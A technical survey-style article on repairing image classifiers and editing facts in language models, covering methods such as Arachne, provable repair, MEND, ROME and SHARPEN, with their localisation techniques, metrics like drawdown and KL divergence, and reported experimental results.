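# From Neural Network Repair to Model Editing of Large Language Models

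## Why trained networks are patched, and what a patch must do

Neural network repair and model editing correct particular mistakes of a trained neural network by changing a small part of it, without retraining the whole network. Software engineers began publishing such methods for image classifiers around 2019 and mostly call them repair. Machine-learning researchers began applying similar methods to facts in language models in 2021 and mostly call them editing. In both fields, a change that corrects one answer can disturb many others, because a network has no single line of code behind any one answer.

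### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector v by a matrix W of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function σ, so its output is σ(Wv). The next layer takes that output as its input. One common choice of σ, the ReLU, keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and returns a score for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

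To set a network's weights, a training program runs examples with known answers through the network and measures the error with a loss function. For each weight, it computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times, without a person choosing the value of any particular weight.

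A language model is a network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It answers a question by generating a likely continuation. Most language models are transformers, which pass one vector per token through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward step, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each vector separately.

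The MLP consists of two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. Leaving out some constants and rescaling, it replaces the vector h with

h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

Multiplying h by W₁ produces one number per row of W₁, which is large when h resembles that row. W₂ has one column for each of these numbers. The block multiplies each column by its number and adds the results to h. If some rows produce large numbers for text about a particular country, the matching columns can make the model more likely to produce words associated with that country. In practice, such information is spread over many rows and columns. The matrices are also large. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the editing method MEND, puts the length of h at about 10,000 for some models, so even a square matrix would hold about 100 million weights.

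### Why not simply train again

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, begin with a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 weights, labels "sea lion" with 99% confidence. In their experiment on nine classes of image, SqueezeNet correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary validation images, but only 18.6% of a collection of natural photographs that classifiers commonly get wrong.

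The obvious remedy is to add the squirrel to the training set with its correct label and retrain the network. For SqueezeNet this takes days or weeks, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur, and large language models are far more expensive to retrain. The training set may also be unavailable because it contains private medical records or a company's intellectual property, because its owner lost it, or because privacy rules forced its deletion. Even when retraining is possible, it doesn't guarantee that the network will label the squirrel correctly. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), which introduced the repair method Arachne, points out that training optimizes overall accuracy. A retrained network can be more accurate overall and still make the mistake that retraining was meant to fix.

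Earlier repair work accepted retraining and tried to make it more efficient. In *MODE*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) argued that engineers cannot fix a network by changing individual weights, because they cannot interpret them, and that the only remedy is more training data. They proposed a way to choose that data. Suppose a digit classifier often mistakes a 6 for a 5. MODE finds the neurons (the individual entries of a layer's output) that matter when the classifier correctly recognises a 5, and those that matter when it wrongly answers "5". It compares the two groups to identify the neurons tied to the mistake, then selects new training images that strongly affect those neurons.

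In one test the classifier recognised only 74% of the 5s. Ma and colleagues first tried 14 image generators, each supplying 40,000 extra training images, but none of these sets raised this to 83%, even after an hour of training. MODE reached 94% in five minutes. However, the problem was small, as the original training had taken under 20 minutes, and MODE needs a supply of further images to choose from. Ma and colleagues located the neurons responsible but did not change the weights around them. Sohn and colleagues did so a year later.

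Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining. It continues gradient descent from the existing weights using only a small set of new examples, so it doesn't need the original data. Its weakness is forgetting, because the steps that correct the new examples also shift weights that other answers depend on. Sohn and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that often mistook cats for dogs. They continued its training on five of the misclassified cats and 200 images that it already got right. (They call this retraining, but it is fine-tuning as defined here.) Over the 10,000 test images, the extra training corrected 549 answers on average and broke 452. The broken answers included about 80 automobiles and 89 horses, which were unrelated to the cat errors. Sohn and colleagues had deliberately under-trained this classifier, so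 it had more room to improve than usual.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's SqueezeNet was already well trained, so it had less to gain from fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it until it classified all 752 of the difficult photographs correctly, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 13.4 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on the settings. The settings mattered far more for a classifier of handwritten digits. With the same amount of repair data, its accuracy fell by 56 points at one learning rate (the size of each gradient step) and by 8.3 at another.

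The evidence from language models is more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned models on one example at a time and tested them on that example and variants of it. With distilGPT-2, a small text generator, the edits succeeded 29% of the time, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.938. With T5-XXL, a question-answering model of 11 billion weights, they succeeded 87% of the time, and accuracy elsewhere fell by less than a tenth of a point. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the T5 models had not finished learning to answer questions, so that almost any further training did them no harm. Plain fine-tuning therefore does not damage every model, but nothing in the procedure prevents damage, and the person applying it may not notice until later.

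### Whether a network can contain a fault

Software engineers brought the word "fault" to network repair, where it fits awkwardly. A fault in a program is a mistake that somebody wrote, but nobody wrote the weights that make a network classify a squirrel as a sea lion. Sohn and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and some of it is expected. They leave the question open and keep the word for convenience. In *Arachne*, the revised version of the same paper, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) grant that some faults in networks are ordinary mistakes, such as a badly chosen layer, but maintain that the misclassifications they repair are not.

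Other researchers use the word only for the ordinary kind. *DeepFD* (2022), which presents a tool for diagnosing deep-learning programs, defines a fault as a human-made mistake in the program that leads to inadequate performance. The benchmark in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) takes a similar view. A typical entry records that layers 1 and 3 have the wrong activation function, the σ of the formulas above. On this view, the squirrel is weak evidence of a fault. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) and *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) both note that a wrong prediction need not indicate a bug, because a statistical model always has some residual error.

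Ma and colleagues instead define a bug by behaviour. A network has a bug if its accuracy on some label is lower than the same architecture would reach with training data that perfectly matched the real world. Nobody can compute that ideal accuracy, so they use a generous standard and count any improvement in the test score as a fix.

The disagreement also affects how methods are tested. Testing whether a method can find a faulty weight requires a weight that is known to be faulty, and trained networks do not come with one. For the revised paper, Sohn and colleagues added random noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the test predictions changed, then checked whether Arachne could find it. When a mistake arises naturally, there is no such known location. There are only weights that would correct the answer if adjusted, and several different sets may do so. Localisation, the choice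 of which weights to change, then means finding a good place to intervene, which is a more modest achievement than finding a cause.

The word fits facts in language models even less well. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2019 that, when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson. Such a model may reproduce its training text correctly and still be wrong because the world has changed. The corrected answer, Boris Johnson, is now out of date too. Andy Burnham was prime minister by October 2026, according to Petrov's *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026), and was the seventh in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). A model kept current by editing alone would have needed a new edit for each of Johnson's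 four successors.

In practice, researchers in both fields specify behaviour and set causes aside. Someone supplies an input and the output they want, and that specification determines whether the patch is good. This avoids the philosophical question, but the judgement then depends heavily on how completely the specification describes what people want.

### Four requirements

Let f be the original model and f′ the patched one. Let xₑ be the input that prompted the patch and yₑ the output that someone wants for it. Reliability means that the patched model gives the wanted output on that very input:

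f′(xₑ) = yₑ

The patched SqueezeNet must classify the photograph as "fox squirrel", and the patched 2019 model must output "Boris Johnson" for the question about the prime minister. Some papers call this property efficacy.

Taken alone, reliability is easy to achieve. A programmer can put a lookup table in front of the network that intercepts xₑ and returns yₑ. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, reject this solution because it fails as soon as the camera moves or the user rephrases the sentence. Generality is the requirement that rules it out. Let N(xₑ) be the neighbourhood of xₑ, meaning the set of inputs that ought to receive the same correction. Then

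f′(x) = yₑ for every x in N(xₑ)

"Who is the UK PM?" belongs in the neighbourhood of the longer question. Mitchell and colleagues also allow a neighbour's correct answer to differ from yₑ. Sinitsin and colleagues formally list reliability, locality and efficiency but not generality, so a lookup table satisfies all three of their requirements. Sotoudeh and Thakur included generality in April 2021, calling it generalisation, and Mitchell and colleagues included it in October.

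The formula does not specify which inputs belong to N(xₑ), and sometimes there is no clear way to decide. Sotoudeh and Thakur could test generality on handwritten digits blurred by artificial fog, where the neighbourhood is other fogged digits, but not on their difficult photographs, which shared no feature for a repair to extend to.

Locality requires that answers to unrelated inputs stay as they were. Mitchell and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives to output y on input x, and p′(y|x) for the patched model's. For a single input,

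KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p′(y|x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The value is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. A patch is local if the expected value over unrelated inputs,

E[ KL( p(·|x) ‖ p′(·|x) ) ],

is small. An unrelated input here might be "What team does Messi play for?" Suppose the original model gives one club a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the patch shifts these to 0.8 and 0.2. The top answer is the same as before, yet the divergence is about 0.04 (with natural logarithms). KL divergence therefore registers damage that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. For classifiers, Sinitsin and colleagues use a coarser version, the share of control inputs on which the predicted label changes.

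Reliability and generality conflict with locality. A model that answers "Boris Johnson" to everything is perfectly reliable and general on the prime-minister question, while perfect locality can be had by not patching the model. When Mitchell and colleagues edited a small T5 model's answer to the long question about the UK, its answer to the short version also changed to "Boris Johnson", and it still named Narendra Modi as prime minister of India. But when they corrected the name of Mexico's president to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model began to give the same name for the vice president. Its earlier answer to that question had also been wrong, so an accuracy score would show no damage.

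Efficiency is the last requirement, and it has no agreed formula. Mitchell and colleagues ask that an editor take little time and memory both to prepare and to apply. MEND needs less than a day of preparation on a single graphics processor, even for models of more than 10 billion weights, and then applies each edit quickly. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, complain that papers tend to neglect efficiency, although it is a main reason to edit a model. If retraining were fast and cheap, and the data always available, the case for patching would be much weaker.

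### Drawdown

Many papers report damage as drawdown, the performance lost on inputs that the correction was not meant to touch. The word covers several different calculations. Write a for accuracy before the patch and a′ for accuracy after it:

- Sinitsin and colleagues take the absolute change in the error rate, |a − a′|, and average it over many separate edits.
- Sotoudeh and Thakur take the signed loss, a − a′, which is negative when the patch happens to improve accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues do the same, and substitute the rise in perplexity for models that generate text.
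- Mazzia and colleagues take the relative loss, 1 − a′/a.

The fine-tuned cat classifier shows how much the choice of definition matters. It initially classified 69.99% of the test images correctly. Fine-tuning corrected 549 errors and introduced 452 new ones, a net improvement of 97 images in 10,000. If we treat this as the result of a single patch, the drawdown is about 1 point by the absolute definition, −1 point by the signed one and −1.4% by the relative one. At least a tenth of all predictions changed, but you can't tell that from any of these figures.

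The choice of test images can reverse the sign of the drawdown. About 200 of the corrected images were cats, which the patch was meant to affect. Without the cats, the same procedure corrected about 349 images and broke about 448, so the signed drawdown on the other nine classes is a loss of roughly 1.1 points. Drawdown figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula and leave out the same images or questions.

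### The main methods by date

The best-known methods appeared within three years of one another:

- **December 2019:** Arachne selects a few weights of a classifier and searches for better values.
- **2020:** Editable Neural Networks prepares a network during training so that later corrections take only a few gradient steps.
- **2020:** GAN rewriting alters a rule inside an image generator (a generative adversarial network, or GAN) by changing one layer.
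- **April 2021:** Provable repair uses linear programming to compute the smallest change to a single layer that guarantees the wanted outputs.
- **October 2021:** MEND trains small auxiliary networks that convert a fine-tuning gradient into an edit.
- **December 2021:** Classifier rewriting carries the GAN method over to image classifiers.
- **February 2022:** ROME writes one fact into one MLP matrix of a language model.
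- **October 2022:** MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once, spread over several layers.

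## Finding the weights to change

A repair method that corrects a mistake by changing a few weights must first choose which ones to change. Software engineers already had a procedure for the equivalent problem in ordinary programs, called fault localisation. A common version records which lines of code run during each test, and treats a line as suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. *DeepFault* (2019) applied the idea to neurons to test networks. It looks for the neurons most closely linked to a network's errors and generates new inputs that activate them, but does not change the weights. Arachne, which followed in December 2019, scores individual weights and then changes them.

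### Scoring single weights

In the 2019 version of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues considered only the weights that feed the output layer, to keep the search small. In their CIFAR-10 classifier this layer takes in 4,096 numbers and returns ten scores, so it still has 40,960 weights. Let oᵢ be the i-th number coming in, oⱼ the j-th score going out, wᵢⱼ the weight that connects them, and L the loss on the images that the classifier gets wrong. Arachne proceeds in three steps:

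1. It computes the gradient ∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oⱼ)(∂oⱼ/∂wᵢⱼ) for every weight in the layer, and keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each misclassified image.
2. For each weight that remains, it computes the forward impact oᵢwᵢⱼ, which is the amount that the weight contributes to score j.
3. It selects the Pareto front, meaning the weights that no other candidate beats on both gradient and forward impact.

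A weight with a large forward impact strongly influences the current answer, though it may not be responsible for the mistake. Sohn and colleagues therefore treat gradient and impact as separate goals and use a Pareto front to select weights. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.9 and an impact of 0.1, B has 0.5 and 0.6, and C has 0.4 and 0.5. B scores higher than C on both measures, so Arachne drops C. It keeps A and B because each scores higher than the other on one measure. When Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne five misclassified images at a time, the front held about five weights on average. A search algorithm then looks for better values for those weights.

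The tests of Arachne used under-trained classifiers for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. Arachne was run 30 times on each dataset, each time to correct one misclassified image without causing errors on any of 200 images that the classifier already got right. It succeeded in 20% of runs on Fashion-MNIST, 63% on GTSRB and 37% on CIFAR-10. Choosing weights by gradient alone succeeded in 27% of runs on GTSRB and 20% on CIFAR-10. Choosing weights from the layer at random never repaired anything.

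Sohn and colleagues concluded that localisation is a necessary step, but the comparison was uneven. The two simpler methods selected one weight per image to be corrected, and this test had only one image. Changing a single random weight out of 40,960 was unlikely to correct it. Some of the advantage of full localisation may therefore come from changing several weights rather than choosing them well. The samples were also small. On CIFAR-10, the 37% and 20% correspond to 11 and 6 runs out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

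The revised paper, which Sohn and colleagues published in an ACM journal in July 2023, replaces this test and redesigns the localisation. Arachne now considers weights from the whole network. A weight in an early layer doesn't feed the output directly, so its forward impact becomes a product of two factors:

[ oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ ] × ∂O/∂oⱼ

The bracket is the share of neuron j's input that comes through this weight, and ∂O/∂oⱼ is the effect of neuron j on the network's final output O. Arachne also computes both scores twice, once on misclassified images and once on an equal number of correctly classified ones, and divides:

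score = score on errors / (1 + score on correct images)

A weight that matters for every image now gets a low score, just as a debugger ignores a line of code that runs in every test.

In the test with one deliberately altered weight, Sohn and colleagues measured how high each method ranked that weight. On the clothing classifier, full localisation ranked it above 99.45% of the others on average, compared with 92.37% for gradient alone and 47.26% for a random ordering. On the other two classifiers, full localisation and gradient alone both scored above 98%. The clothing classifier has about 79,400 weights, so even at 99.45%, roughly 440 of them ranked ahead of the altered one, and Arachne changes only about eight. The test also favours gradients, because Sohn and colleagues altered only weights whose gradient to the output was above average.

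The results were less impressive for natural mistakes. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of each classifier's test errors, again in 30 runs. This time all three methods chose about the same number of weights, between 8 and 14.

| Dataset | Choice of weights | Given errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full localisation | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
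| CIFAR-10 | Gradient only | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Full localisation | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient only | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| GTSRB | Full localisation | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| GTSRB | Gradient only | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| GTSRB | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

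(The paper's text puts the first break rate at 0.31%, but only the 3.1% in its table fits the net loss of 14 answers.)

Choosing the same number of weights at random still repairs some errors, and on clothing images it corrects more than half as many as full localisation. Choosing weights by gradient alone corrects more errors than full localisation on two of the three datasets, but it breaks more correct answers on all three. Sohn and colleagues suspect that gradient alone picks some weights with little forward impact, so the search has to change those weights a lot to change the answer, which disturbs other images. On this evidence, forward impact helps mainly by limiting damage, and it helps a lot only on CIFAR-10.

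### Choosing a layer

Choosing which layer to edit is coarser than choosing which weights to edit, but it can make a larger difference. Sinitsin and colleagues measured this on a ResNet-18, an image classifier with an initial layer, four chains of layers and a final layer. They made 1,000 separate edits to a CIFAR-10 model, each time assigning a random and usually wrong label to a test image. They compared plain gradient descent with RMSProp, a variant that scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. The table gives the average absolute drawdown in percentage points.

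| Part edited | Gradient descent | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8 | 2.29 |
| Chain 1 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Chain 2 | 7.7 | 1.85 |
| Chain 3 | 5.3 | 1.77 |
| Chain 4 | 4.76 | 1.99 |

Editing the first chain did by far the most damage with either method, probably because every later layer depends on that chain's output, so a change there affects images of every class. With RMSProp, editing any one of the last three chains worked better than editing the whole network, but with plain gradient descent, restricting the edit to any one chain made the drawdown worse.

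Provable repair, the linear-programming method of 2021, produced a similar pattern on SqueezeNet. Drawdown was consistently lower for repairs to late layers and could be much higher for repairs to early ones. When correcting all 752 difficult photographs, the method found a solution in seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the other. The last layer isn't always the best choice. In a three-layer digit classifier, repairing the last layer reduced accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the layer before it. These results are a good reason to avoid the first layers of an image classifier, but finding the best layer still requires trying several.

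### Tracing a fact through a language model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looks for facts in a language model by intervening while the model runs. Its procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every internal state, meaning the vector for each token after each layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. This obscures the subject of the prompt, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The restored run uses the same noise, but the experimenter replaces the state at one token and one layer with the saved clean state before the model continues. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information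 that the answer depends on.

Write P for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* for the corrupted run, and P*(h) for the run that restores state h. Then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.02, and restoring one state raises it to 0.32. The total effect is then 0.90, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.30.

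Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt had strong effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was a second group of important states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. When only the MLPs' contributions at that token were restored, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention.

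They then tested whether the middle MLPs retrieve the fact or only pass information along. They restored states as before, but held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, because retrieving the fact depended on MLPs in later layers. Restoring a state in higher layers still worked, because that state already included what the MLPs had added. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. Their editing method, ROME, therefore writes each new fact into one MLP matrix in the middle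 of the model.

Causal tracing locates hidden states, not weights. The state at layer 15, for example, includes everything the earlier layers have added, so a strong effect there doesn't show which weight matrix caused it, let alone which entries in that matrix.

Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used gradients to look for something smaller. They worked with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and scored individual MLP neurons, the entries of σ(W₁h). Let a be a neuron's actual value on a prompt and P(z) the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets that neuron to z. The neuron's score is its integrated gradient:

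a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

In practice, a program raises the neuron from zero to its actual value in small steps, adds up the gradients at each step and scales the result by a. If the other neurons stay fixed, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. An ordinary gradient, taken only at the actual value, can be close to zero even for an important neuron if the model already gives its answer a probability close to 1. The neurons with the highest scores are the "knowledge neurons" for that fact.

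Like Arachne's localisation, integrated gradients uses gradients and activations to pick out small parts of a network. Causal tracing instead starts from a corrupted run and restores the original activations in parts of the network. Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT models and found causal tracing more informative.

### Whether to edit where the fact is found

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that a model should be edited where a trace shows it holds a fact. Meng and colleagues had relied on averages over many facts, but this paper tested each fact separately. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completes correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset built by Meng and colleagues that pairs each factual prompt with a false answer. For the prompt "Autonomous University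 of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is "Spain" and the false one is "Sweden".

Hase and colleagues traced each fact and recorded the tracing effect at each layer, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. (They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, so the location is somewhat blurred.) Many facts had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to write the false answer into each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

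rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p′ the probability after it. If the assumption were right, edits would score higher at layers where the fact had a strong trace. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

They also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each quantity explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. So once we know which layer ROME edited, also knowing the tracing effect barely improves a prediction of the rewrite score.

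These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME succeeded at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Most of the variation that "choice of layer" explains must therefore be the difference between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for a trace to predict. However, they found the same result when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset.

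They also tried to design an editing task that tracing would predict. In four variants of the Madrid example, the edit had to:

- produce whatever the model had answered when noise hid the university's name
- make "Spain" less likely
- make "Spain" more likely
- produce "Spain" even when noise hid the university's name

They ran each variant, along with the original task, using ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning that limit how far any weight can move. The choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for other predictors to explain than in the first experiment. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure by at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came from fine-tuning on the last variant, which uses the same noisy input as tracing but has little practical use.

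Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation close to Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit at one layer may be able to override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues admit this is puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they leave the explanation for others to test. Meng and colleagues also cite a finding that swapping a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour, whereas Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers does great damage.

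The result undermines a common way of confirming that a localisation method works. Dai and colleagues, for example, checked their knowledge neurons by amplifying or suppressing them and watching the model express the fact more or less strongly. This check shows that the answer can be changed at that place, but not that the place is better than others or that the fact is stored only there. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is useless. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it edits using that token than with other tokens. Their experiments cover only short English prompts about simple facts, and models of up to 6 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

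### The same doubt about classifiers

Software engineers raised a milder objection to localisation in classifiers. *ArchRepair* (2021) argued that earlier methods were less flexible in real applications because they considered only individual neurons in a fixed architecture. It instead located a vulnerable block of layers and repaired the block's structure and weights together. This changed the size of the target but kept the assumption that the vulnerable part should be found before the repair.

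Later work has mostly tried to improve the search. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented SHARPEN, which ranks neurons by Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. In SHARPEN, the members are neurons and the winnings are the network's output. Exact values would take far too long to compute, so SHARPEN approximates them with Deep SHAP, which needs one backward pass through the network and a set of reference inputs for comparison.

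Sun and colleagues explain the method with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants by adding marked images to the training data. The network behaves normally until the mark appears, and then gives the label that the attacker chose. SHARPEN processes a marked image with both the attacked network and a clean copy from before the attack. For each layer l with M activations, it compares the Shapley values S in the two networks:

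C(l) = (1/M) Σₖ |S_attacked(k) − S_clean(k)|

The method selects the layers with the highest scores, and the neurons in those layers whose values differ most. In the VGG16 classifier, the two highest-scoring layers were fully connected layers at the end of the network. Sun and colleagues repaired those together with two late convolutional layers, so here too the chosen weights were near the output.

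The localisation took 12 seconds on VGG16, compared with more than nine hours for CARE, an earlier repair method that locates neurons by causal analysis. But the backdoor example assumes that someone still has a clean copy of the network, which they could use instead of repairing the backdoored one.

To test the ranking, Sun and colleagues repaired the highest-ranked neurons, the lowest-ranked ones and a random selection of the same size. Repairing the top neurons cut the success rate of a backdoor attack by 99.1%, compared with 0.5% for the random neurons and less than 0.1% for the lowest-ranked. For adversarial images, which carry small distortions designed to fool the network, the reduction was 95.0% for the top neurons and under 1% for the others. The contrast was weaker for racial bias in an income predictor, where repairing the top neurons reduced the bias by 90.8% and repairing random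 ones reduced it by 36.4%.

This is much stronger evidence for choosing carefully than Arachne's experiments provide. However, the test has no gradient-only baseline. In Arachne's revised experiments, that baseline came closer to full localisation than any other competitor, and sometimes corrected more errors than full localisation did. The test therefore shows that SHARPEN's ranking is far better than chance, but not that Shapley values are better than gradients. It also does not show that the selected neurons are the only good place for a repair, a question Hase and colleagues asked about layers.

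SHARPEN's results may be compatible with those of Hase and colleagues because the choices they tested differ so much in scale. SHARPEN did best on one backdoor task when it selected 20 neurons, and Arachne changes about a dozen weights. When a method can adjust so little, a poor selection may include nothing that can change the answer. ROME selects only a layer, and can then change any entry in a matrix that holds about 67 million weights in GPT-J. This is enough freedom to write a fact into almost any layer, whether or not the model already used that layer to recall it.

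## Repairing classifiers by search and by linear programming

After choosing which weights to change, a repair method must find new values for them. Arachne does this by trial and error, putting candidate values into the network and running images through it. Provable repair first alters the network's structure so that it can write the wanted outputs as inequalities, then solves for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies them.

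### Arachne's search

Arachne changes only a few weights, so a patch is a short list of numbers. Sohn and colleagues search for a good list with particle swarm optimisation. The swarm consists of 100 particles, and each particle has a position x, whose coordinates are candidate values for the chosen weights, and a velocity v. Arachne draws the starting positions from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the trained weights of the output layer, and sets every velocity to zero. In each round it scores all the positions and then moves the particles:

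v ← χ [ v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x) ]

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has found so far, and g is the best that any particle has found. The factors r₁ and r₂ are drawn at random every round, and χ is a constant of about 0.73 that makes the swarm converge. Each particle moves towards its own best position and the swarm's, and the randomness makes it explore the space around them. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds in a row bring no improvement.

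The score of a position is its fitness. Arachne computes it from the misclassified images it has to correct and from 200 images that the network already classifies correctly:

fitness = (N_fixed + 1) / (L_wrong + 1) + (N_kept + 1) / (L_right + 1)

N_fixed counts the misclassified images that now get the right label, and N_kept counts the protected images that still do. L_wrong and L_right are the losses on the misclassified and protected images, respectively. Most small changes to a weight don't flip any label, so the counts alone would rarely distinguish a better change from a worse one. The losses show whether a change moves the scores in the right direction even when no label flips.

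The two terms differ greatly in size. Suppose there is one image to correct, with a loss of 3, and 200 protected images with an average loss of 0.1. The first term is 0.25 and the second is about 183. Correcting the image and cutting its loss to 0.5 adds about 1.1 to the fitness. If the same change raises the average loss on the protected images from 0.1 to 0.11, it lowers the fitness by about 1.6, even though no label has changed on those images. The search would therefore reject the correction. This may be one reason why Arachne often leaves its target uncorrected but rarely breaks a protected image.

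### Arachne against further training

Sohn and colleagues report three rates. The repair rate is the share of the given errors that a patch corrects. The break rate is the share of the 200 protected images that the classifier gets wrong after the patch. The success rate is the share of runs that correct at least one error and leave every protected image correctly classified.

They compared Arachne with fine-tuning on the same images, five errors of one kind at a time. A run counted as a success if it corrected at least one of the five errors and broke none of the 200 protected images. For birds that the CIFAR-10 classifier mistook for deer, fine-tuning had the higher repair rate, 75% against Arachne's 44%. But it also broke about 1% of the protected images, so its success rate was only 20%, compared with 80% for Arachne. For one common error on traffic signs, Arachne had a repair rate of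 52% and a success rate of 53%, while fine-tuning had 10% on both. The success rate is a lopsided measure, because breaking a single protected image makes a run a failure even if it corrects all five errors.

The repair of a CIFAR-10 classifier that mistook some cats for dogs shows the effect on other images more clearly. Given five of the misclassified cat images, Arachne reduced this kind of error by 27.5% in the training data and by 21.3% in the test data. The table shows how the repair affected the classification of the 10,000 test images, with counts averaged over 30 runs and rounded.

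| Test images | Arachne | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cats corrected | 90 | 200 |
| Other images corrected | 16 | 349 |
| Dogs broken | 51 | 92 |
| Other images broken | 47 | 360 |
| Net change in correct answers | +8 | +97 |

Arachne broke about a fifth as many images as fine-tuning did, but it also corrected only about a fifth as many. It broke roughly 0.9 images for every one it corrected, compared with 0.8 for fine-tuning. Just over half of the images it broke were dogs. It moved the boundary between cats and dogs and left most other classes alone. Its advantage is that the disturbance is smaller and more predictable for someone who cares about cats and can accept some loss on dogs. On clothing images, it broke more test images (89) than it corrected (67).

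The comparison slightly overstates fine-tuning's overall accuracy, because Sohn and colleagues stopped it when accuracy on the test images began to fall. They also call their fine-tuning baseline too simple and don't present Arachne as a substitute for proper training. They think a patch shifts a network's priorities without adding knowledge, and is useful mainly until somebody can retrain the network.

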